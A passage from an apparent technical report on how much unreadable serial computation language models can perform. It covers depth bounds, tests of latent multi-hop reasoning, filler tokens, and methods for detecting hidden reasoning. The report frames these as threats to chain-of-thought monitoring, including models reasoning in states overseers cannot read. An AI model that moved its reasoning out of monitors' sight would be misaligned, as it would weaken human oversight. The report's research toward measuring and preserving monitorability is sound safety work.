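The two groups disagree about at least one design. Some experimental models pass on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable because it still consists of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures when it learned from text. For 1,000 steps of reasoning, their depth estimates would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

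The same question arises for Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a released model. It writes a block of tokens by starting with random ones and refining them together in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends possible tokens. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth bound of 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would normally reduce the higher bound to about a third of that figure.

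To see which figure is more appropriate, they restricted the blend to the eight most likely tokens at each position. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed about the same, so the model doesn't seem to need the rest of each list. A separate experiment kept only tokens above a probability threshold, and most of those were the final token at that position, a similar one, or a token from a nearby position. These results are fairly good evidence for the lower figure, at least on these tasks. Engels and colleagues caution that a future model trained differently could have less readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as deep because their rule does not depend on such experiments.

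### What shallow networks cannot compute

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that limited depth restricts what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps. The relevant class, TC⁰, consists of functions that circuits of some fixed depth can compute for inputs of any length n, using a number of gates polynomial in n. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 exactly when most of their inputs are 1. A large sum therefore takes a constant number of steps, not log₂ n as in the Gemma calculations.

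*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is in TC⁰ if its numerical precision is proportional to log n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

One task that is probably outside TC⁰ is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. A person would follow the instructions one by one. Under the standard but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no circuit family of fixed depth and polynomial size can do this for every n, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example, planning when actions have uncertain results. Under similarly accepted conjectures, even circuits whose depth grows as log n cannot solve it in general.

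Chain of thought removes the limit by letting the model store intermediate results as tokens. To simulate a circuit of m gates, a transformer can write the value of one gate per token. In each forward pass, attention finds the values the next gate needs, and the feed-forward block computes its result. With m tokens, a shallow transformer can therefore evaluate the circuit, even if its depth is m. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved a precise version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

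The content of the tokens matters. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC⁰ even with polynomially many filler tokens added to the input. Filler lets the network do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

A little extra depth, from adding layers or looping them, can also make some tasks possible without any written reasoning. A network can solve the cup problem by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, so 1,024 instructions need only ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows as log n, where n is the input length, can solve a broad class of similar tracking problems and can tell whether two points in a graph are connected.

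These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show which tasks a particular model will fail, and neither do the numerical bounds. The ring-of-cells task takes about 7,000 elementary steps for 1,000 ticks, fewer than the 11,662 in Gemma 3 27B's bound. But a transformer uses most of its steps for long sums and normalisation. If Gemma advanced the ring by one tick per layer, it would complete only 62 ticks in a forward pass. Researchers need behavioural tests to find out how much of its depth a model can use.

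### Calculating depth for deployed models

To run the calculation, an outsider needs the architecture but not the weights. For a standard transformer, this means the number of layers, the main widths, the attention pattern and the maximum context length. For newer designs, the outsider also needs to know whether information can pass from a late layer to an early one without becoming text, for example through a shared cache or a stored memory. To apply the stricter rule for readability, the outsider also needs an outline of the training method.

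Unusual components need to be examined individually. Sheffield and colleagues attribute 12,200 steps of DeepSeek V4 Pro's depth to a procedure that repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers. Each table has only 16 numbers and the procedure has no learned parameters, so it can hardly contain hidden reasoning. They call the high figure a flaw in their definition.

Google DeepMind has come closest to reporting depth for models in public use. Engels and colleagues give bounds for the two larger Gemma 4 models, as well as for Gemma 4 E2B (8,978) and E4B (10,886). But these models have open weights, so anyone could calculate their depth.

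No developer appears to have published a figure for the computational depth of a closed model, but OpenAI has made a relative claim. After press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", or looped layers, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered the concern that such models might reason in ways people can't read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

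The quoted statement doesn't specify whether the claim covers the whole path between readable points or only one forward pass. If it covers the whole path, it rules out long latent reasoning, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands. A claim about one forward pass doesn't rule out unreadable information passing from one token to the next. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't use the ratio to calculate Astra's absolute depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

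Redwood Research wants companies to publish the distribution of depths across their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to have third parties verify it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need chain of thought for serial reasoning. Published depths would let outsiders judge whether companies follow that advice.

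Until then, outsiders can only extrapolate from open-weight models. Sheffield and colleagues find none with a depth above 17,000 by their method, apart from models that reason in unreadable states, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They estimate that continued scaling of ordinary transformers would increase depth by about 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years. A much faster rise would suggest a change in architecture, but outsiders couldn't see it directly without disclosure.

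## Testing how much depth a model uses

Llama 3 8B's opaque serial depth of about 2,500 steps is only an upper bound, and a trained network may do much less work in sequence. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The test prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. To answer, a model had to follow one link and then retrieve the year. Guessing would score 33%, and the transformers scored about 50%. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

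A network of that size could carry out far more than two steps. Whether it learns to use that capacity depends on its training, so nobody can calculate this from the architecture. Researchers who have the weights can measure it by interfering with individual layers. Those without the weights can test this by asking questions that take several steps and letting the model write only the answer.

### Skipping layers and reading early predictions

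Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers, so a researcher can skip one layer and still run the others. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer open-weight model. They used ten grade-school maths problems and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Layers in the first half strongly affected the layers after them, while those in the second half had little effect on each other, although they mattered just as much for predicting the next token. The later layers therefore do useful work, but most of them don't depend much on the layer before. On this evidence, the longest chain of layers that build on each other is probably closer to 40 than to 80.

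The logit lens shows what a network would predict if it stopped early. The researcher converts the list of numbers after a chosen layer directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions start to approach the final one around the middle of the network, which is also where the layers stop affecting each other.

Pruning removes layers permanently. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half the layers of a network without much effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although maths scores fell. Other groups skipped layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and again performance held up on most tasks but not on maths. A pruning result therefore applies only to the tasks tested afterwards.

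If models used their depth to build on earlier results, harder problems should rely more on late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts that a question chained together. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal activity of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

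Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these methods into numbers. They defined effective depth as the layer where a network switches from building its prediction to refining it, and located the switch in three ways:

- where layers stop erasing parts of the running list and start strengthening what is there
- where the gap between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum
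- where the top five tokens of the early prediction first overlap the final five by more than 30%

The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths.

| Model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Prediction gap | Top-five overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

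Effective depth stayed at roughly the same fraction of total layers as the models grew. It also changed little between easy and hard tasks, or after training on long chains of thought. But the three methods gave estimates from 46 to 60 layers for the 32B model. For one 1.5B model, the prediction-gap method gave layer 1 on grade-school maths and layer 24 on competition maths. Hu and colleagues concede that their measures are somewhat unstable, so any figure for effective depth needs to be reported with the method used.

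Both studies also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which may be easy to predict, so the averages may have hidden some of the depth that models use. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) restricted answers to a single token. The models read family stories, for example that Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, and had to complete a sentence with Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The stories chained together two to ten relations. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

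Curth and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 such stories. When they adjusted all the parameters, the models used clearly more layers for longer stories but lost their general ability to write language. When they adjusted only the attention blocks, the models kept that ability, but the increase in layers used was weaker. Models can apparently learn to use more of their depth if training rewards it, although general language work takes up some of the layers. The largest network in these three studies has 70 billion parameters, so the fractions may not hold for frontier models.

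### Requiring an immediate answer

A tester without access to the weights could ask a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the singer Adele was born. Adele was born in 1988 and Seoul hosted the Games that year, so the answer is South Korea. The model has to work out the year before it can recall the host, and it must reply with only the country.

Suppose a tester writes 200 questions like this about different people and also asks the model for each fact separately. The model knows both facts for 160 of the questions, and the tester drops the rest. A model that always combined the facts it knew would get all 160 right. To estimate how many it could get right by guessing, the tester removes the names and asks about "the year the person was born". If the model then always answers "the United States" and is right for 32 of the 160, guessing scores 20%.

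Let g be the score from guessing, a the actual score, and c the share of questions on which the model combines the facts. If it guesses on the rest, then

a = c + (1 − c)g, so c = (a − g)/(1 − g)

If the model gets 96 of the 160 right, a is 0.6 and c is 0.5, which means the model used the name to reach the country on about half the questions. Luck can't explain this, because a guesser would get 32 right, give or take about five. If the tester has also ruled out shortcuts from the name to the answer, the model must have found the year and then used it within one forward pass. The same formula gives about a quarter for the 8-billion-parameter transformers that scored 50%.

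A tester who knows only the overall success rates can multiply them to get a rough ceiling. If the success rate is 90% on each fact and the errors are independent, the ceiling is 81% for two lookups and 73% for three.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models this way. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the questions correctly when the linking fact was a country, as in naming the anthem of the country where a university is located. When the linking fact was a year, it answered 5.7% correctly. Its overall score was 7.6%, because only 166 of the 7,232 questions go through a country. A set with more country questions would have given a higher overall score. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8%.

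Newer models do better, but their accuracy still drops sharply on long chains. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters and reasoning switched off. The questions chained up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and the test kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. Working from memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-fact questions, but at most 12% of questions with four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three facts. At six facts, Kimi still scored 29%, compared with about 6% for picking one of the 17 chains at random.

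The number of links doesn't reliably predict difficulty across tasks. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two connections away from a given one. The three models scored 9–40%. In such random networks, about eight points are at that distance, so a random guess would be right roughly 14% of the time. This task takes two links, like the easiest Wikidata questions, but the model also has to consider several neighbours and exclude points it could reach in fewer steps.

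### How a high score can mislead

A model may have memorised a connection that skips the intermediate step. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, but a model could answer "the United States" simply because she is American. The researchers therefore kept only questions where the person and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Models scored about three times as high on comparable questions without these precautions.

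A drop in score on unfamiliar pairings of facts that the model knows separately reveals such shortcuts. Adding a lookup to a question doesn't always force the model to take another step. For example, a model could name the capital of the country that hosted the Olympics in Adele's birth year with two lookups instead of three, because the host city was the capital and the model could go straight from 1988 to Seoul.

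Some problems also look more serial than they are. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. This takes two lookups and an addition, but the lookups can happen at the same time, so the longest chain has two steps. In another of their tasks, a model might have to find 3da − 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The obvious method is to calculate da = 81 first, then the answer, 164. A model could instead combine the two formulas into 6ab − 142 before using the value of ab. On a long chain of such formulas, it could merge neighbours in pairs, as in the cup problem.

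Brauer and colleagues could tell which method DeepSeek V3 used because they had its weights. The logit lens showed the intermediate values appearing in successive layers, in the order the obvious method would compute them. A tester with only text can make the chain longer and watch how the score changes. If the model works step by step, each extra link requires another step, but if it merges neighbouring links, doubling the chain adds only one more round. The tester can also choose tasks with no known way to merge steps, such as the ring of cells updated by Rule 110.

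By the same argument, a model might need only three rounds of merging to follow a chain of five facts stated in a prompt. Facts stored in the model's memory make a stricter test, because each lookup normally depends on the result of the previous one.

A closed model's provider may also run reasoning that it doesn't show. The tester would then credit a single forward pass with work that took hundreds. The most direct check is to time the responses. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias timed seven models from four companies in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) and found much longer delays when the models reasoned step by step. At 100 tokens per second, 500 hidden tokens would add five seconds. Twenty hidden tokens would add only 0.2 seconds, which network delays can easily mask, so the tester should repeat each question many times. The tester should also compare questions of equal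 length that need different numbers of steps. An ordinary transformer takes about equally long to answer either one immediately, while hidden reasoning usually takes longer on the question that needs more steps.

Providers commonly charge for hidden reasoning as output, so a bill for more tokens than the visible answer contains is another sign of it. In Yang and colleagues' test, chain of thought nearly closed the gap between country and year questions, so a model that suddenly does equally well on both may be using hidden reasoning. A better model could produce the same pattern, so the tester needs the timings as well. If the weights are open, the tester can run the model and prevent hidden reasoning. Brauer and colleagues did this for the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 by inserting an empty reasoning section before its answer.

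### Why a low score proves little

Once a tester has ruled out these errors, a high score shows that the model can do at least a certain number of dependent steps on that kind of question. This lower bound on the model's serial work can be compared with the upper bound from its design. A low score doesn't give an upper bound. For example, GPT-4o's 5.7% on the year questions can't reflect a general limit on its depth, because the country questions also needed two lookups and the model had the same layers available for both.

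Small changes to the prompt can raise a model's score a lot without adding layers. One change is to put meaningless filler, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Brauer and colleagues measured accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One remembered fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Sum of two remembered facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
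| Letter from a name the model must look up | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Filler adds parallel work but hardly any serial depth. Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared across the layers in the same order as without it, but were spread over more positions. To check that the model used these values, they replaced its internal activity at the filler positions with activity from a different problem, which changed the answer 35% of the time. A tester who relied on DeepSeek V3's score of 31% on the equations without filler would have missed half of what the same layers could do.

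Filler tokens have only recently started to help general-purpose models without special training. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later found gains in several Gemini and Claude models. According to Brauer and colleagues, he raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require chaining three facts from 18% to 34% by adding 300 counting tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) traces the ability to pretraining and reports larger gains for smaller models.

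The effect of filler on accuracy is not reliable enough to measure depth. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored 90.6% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 percentage points, but lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to almost zero, probably because they changed which task the model performed.

Repeating the whole prompt can help for a different reason. Each token in a transformer can draw only on earlier tokens, so if a list comes before the question, the model first processes the list without access to the question. Leviathan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the 25th name in a list of 50. It scored 21% with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Across 70 combinations of models and tests without reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 and significantly worsened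 them in none. Padding the prompt with full stops did not help. That seems to conflict with the filler results, but Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops, whereas Brauer and colleagues first showed the models five examples that contained filler.

Some failures do come from a shortage of usable layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites findings that networks often retrieve the linking fact but don't use it in their higher layers. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which copying a network's activity from a late layer back to an early one corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. This let the network run some layers again with the linking fact already in place. The network had evidently learned both lookups, but in an order that left too few layers for the second.

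In other cases the model has the correct answer at an intermediate layer but doesn't write it. Curth and colleagues used the logit lens on Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, as it read family stories with ten relations. At some intermediate layers the correct relation was the top prediction for up to half of the stories, but by the last layer this had dropped to 10%, the figure a tester who saw only the text would have recorded. The model's final choice was often a row of underscores, like a blank on a form, possibly because its training had prepared it for a different format.

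## Measuring functional structure with access to the weights

Skipping layers can show when a network reaches its answer, but not how complicated a function it has learned. Researchers who have the weights study that complexity in two ways. Some compute a single number for how simple the whole function is, while others break the network into parts and describe those parts and their connections.

### Description length

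One measure of a function's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. For the ring of 40 cells, the lookup table takes about 44 trillion bits, but a program of a few hundred characters can generate all of it by applying Rule 110. The table and the 15-parameter network compute the same function, so they have the same shortest program. Padding a network doesn't change the length of that program.

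No program can find the length of the shortest description of every string of bits. Suppose a measuring program could. A search program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. The search program might be only 100,000 bits long, including its copy of the measuring program. But the search program is a description of the string it prints, so that string has a description of 100,000 bits, which contradicts the requirement that its shortest description be longer than a million.

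Researchers can still find upper bounds by compressing a network. If one method can't compress it any further, a better one might.

A short description is also of little use if the model predicts badly. The minimum description length principle therefore adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. Under this measure, more data can justify a more complex model. Suppose model A takes 1 million bits to describe and encodes text at 4 bits per token, while model B takes 5 million bits to describe and encodes text at 3 bits per token. For 1 million tokens, the total is 5 million bits with A and 8 million with B. For 10 million tokens, the total is 41 million bits with A and 35 million with B.

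Compression usually changes a network's predictions slightly, so researchers have to choose how much damage to allow. They normally measure the damage by how much the loss rises. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the loss rises by 0.5 nats, the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 61% of what it was.

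In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used this limit of 0.5 nats to compress Pythia models, which are open-weight research models with copies saved throughout training. They rounded every parameter to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that stayed within the limit. Later copies generally needed more values, so the networks became harder to compress as training went on.

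Other ways of compressing the same models gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues split tables of parameters into products of smaller tables, the compressibility of the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training. When they removed attention heads instead, the curves were so jagged that the researchers did not calculate compressibility from them.

### The local learning coefficient

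A network is easy to compress if many nearby settings of its parameters work about as well as the trained one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this idea into a measure. Let w* be the trained parameters and V(ε) the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution is simpler for that network. If m is 1, halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description of the acceptable settings.

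In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the loss rises like a parabola in every direction and λ is d/2. In a neural network, λ can be much lower. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. A parameter with no effect near w*, such as one in an expert that the router never picks, contributes nothing.

Two losses with two parameters each show the difference. Let w₁ and w₂ lie between −1 and 1, with w* at (0, 0).

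For the loss w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1, which is d/2.

For the loss w₁²w₂², the loss is zero wherever either parameter is zero, so the acceptable settings form a cross along the two axes. They satisfy |w₁w₂| < s, where s = √ε. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, every w₂ is acceptable if w₁ is below s, and otherwise w₂ must be below s/w₁. The area of that quarter is

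s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/w₁) dw₁ = s(1 + ln(1/s))

and the total is 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2 and the logarithm appears once, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The table gives the acceptable area as a share of the square, along with the bits needed to single it out.

| Tolerance ε | w₁² + w₂²: share | Bits | w₁²w₂²: share | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 7.0 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 13.6 | 5.6% | 4.2 |
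| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 20.3 | 0.79% | 7.0 |

In the ordinary model, each halving of the tolerance adds one bit. In the other, each halving adds about 0.43 bits between the last two rows, and this figure approaches 0.5 only slowly because of the logarithm. Even a perfect measurement at a realistic tolerance can therefore fail to give the true coefficient.

The coefficient also depends on the network's design. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the output differs from f₂ by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, the squared error grows as the square of the distance from w = 1, so λ is 1/2 and the random table is the simpler function by this measure. They admit the example is contrived, but it means comparisons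 between architectures need care.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimate λ with a sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of data, add a pull back towards the start, and add random noise.
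3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the loss over the settings visited, leaving out the early ones.

The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. The theory recommends β = 1/ln n. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the samples have an average loss of 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1, as it should be. If the loss is flat in many directions, the noise does less damage and the estimate is lower.

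The method worked well in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no nonlinear steps, and there is an exact formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues also tested an image classifier, for which no exact value is available. Training it with larger steps or smaller batches lowered the estimate and improved accuracy on new images, even among versions that fitted the training images almost perfectly.

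The largest language model with a published estimate of λ appears to be the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Urdshals and colleagues report that one estimate took about 3.5 hours on a single NVIDIA H200 processor. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used the same kind of sampling on a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but measured how the model responds to changes in its data rather than estimating λ.

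For the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the estimated coefficients are in the hundreds. An ordinary model with 6.9 billion parameters would have a coefficient of 3.45 billion. Some reduction from that figure is plausible, but Urdshals and colleagues list these estimates as unrealistic.

The formula suggests that the problem was the sampler, which mostly drew broken models rather than ones that work almost as well as the trained model. With nβ set to 30, an estimate of 100 means that the samples' average loss was 3.3 nats above the trained model's. At that level, the probability of the correct token has typically fallen to a twenty-eighth of its original value. The compression tests allowed the loss to rise by only 0.5 nats.

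In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found the same problem in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the pull and not the network. They instead changed one component at a time, within an explicit region where the predictions held steady.

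Sampler settings can affect the estimate more than the network does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for one trained model differed by orders of magnitude when only the strength of the pull and the step size were varied. Estimates are therefore comparable only if the settings are the same. Urdshals and colleagues had to use a smaller step size for larger models, so their results are better suited to following one model through training than to ranking models of different sizes.

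Within one model, the estimate seems to carry some information. Over much of training, it rose in a nearly straight line with the number of values a Pythia model needed after rounding (R² of at least 0.98). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training, and any two steadily rising quantities correlate. The fits also left out some saved copies.

### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

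Training starts from random weights, which could in principle already make the network behave like the trained one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the probability of this happening as a measure of complexity, with a lower probability meaning a more complex network.

A setting of the parameters counts as equivalent if its predictions differ from the trained network's by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.01 nats. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. To estimate the size of the equivalent region, the method searches from the trained parameters in a random direction for the distance at which the divergence reaches the limit. With N parameters, volume grows as the Nth power of distance. The method combines the results for many directions and weights the region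 by how likely the random starting parameters are to fall there.

For the 31-million-parameter Pythia, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. A file with 16 bits per parameter describes the network in less than half as many bits. The estimated probability may be much too low. Training may also have moved the parameters far from typical starting values, which would make them improbable even if the region is large.

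Sampling random directions probably underestimates the volume. Suppose a region has 1,000 dimensions and extends a distance of 1 in half of them and 100 in the other half. The geometric mean of these distances, 10, determines its volume. But almost every random direction has a component along the short dimensions and leaves the region at a distance of about 1.4. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of about (10/1.4)^1000, or roughly 850 orders of magnitude.

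Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring directions in which the loss is flatter, using records that the training algorithm already keeps. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume, so whichever version gives the larger estimate is probably closer to the truth, though they still don't know how close.

The choice of tolerance affects this estimate less than the choice of settings affects the learning coefficient. For Pythia, making the tolerance ten times stricter adds about 15 million to the exponent of 360 million, a change of 4%. The ranking of networks also seems sensible. The estimated probability fell during training, and it was lower for an image classifier deliberately trained to do badly on some images than for one trained normally. But the largest network tested was the Pythia model, which has 31 million parameters.

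### Features and the size of the dictionary

A single number can't describe what a network has learned, so researchers often look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that stand for something recognisable. Many researchers think networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works if only a few features are active at a time.

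A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that takes the list of numbers x at one point in the model and expands it into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, the entries fᵢ are never negative, and α sets the penalty for using many of them. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. The researcher then reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and tries to name what they have in common.

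The researcher chooses the length of f, called the dictionary size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the entries, respectively, were never active in their sample of text. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working features, so the count was still rising with dictionary size.

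Larger dictionaries tend to split features, so a single feature for San Francisco in a small dictionary can become several more specific ones in a larger one. Both versions are valid but differ in detail. The number of features therefore depends on the dictionary as much as on the model, and any reported count should include the dictionary's size, the penalty and the layer.

### Model circuits

A model circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable task. In ordinary networks, these parts are large and tangled. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, nearly all the weights are nonzero.

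The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. A node is a neuron or a single channel that reads or writes one number, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code.

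One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

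Another model circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the whole text, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so this explanation predicts that the model should fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting this new error is better evidence for the explanation than reproducing the answers it was built from.

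These successes are small. Gao and colleagues fully interpreted circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters per token, about 1,000 times as many. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, so Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

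Some of the weights outside the chosen tasks may still be explainable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, but could not do the same for the ordinary models they tested.

For existing large models, Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with features trained to produce the same outputs. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the predicted token. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into error nodes, which have no interpretation.

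The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take the attention weights from the original run as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

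Small errors compound along a chain of features. If error nodes account for 10% of the influence at each of five steps, only 59% of the total influence passes through features at every step. An analyst could correctly name every feature in such a graph and still miss about two-fifths of the computation.

### Modularity

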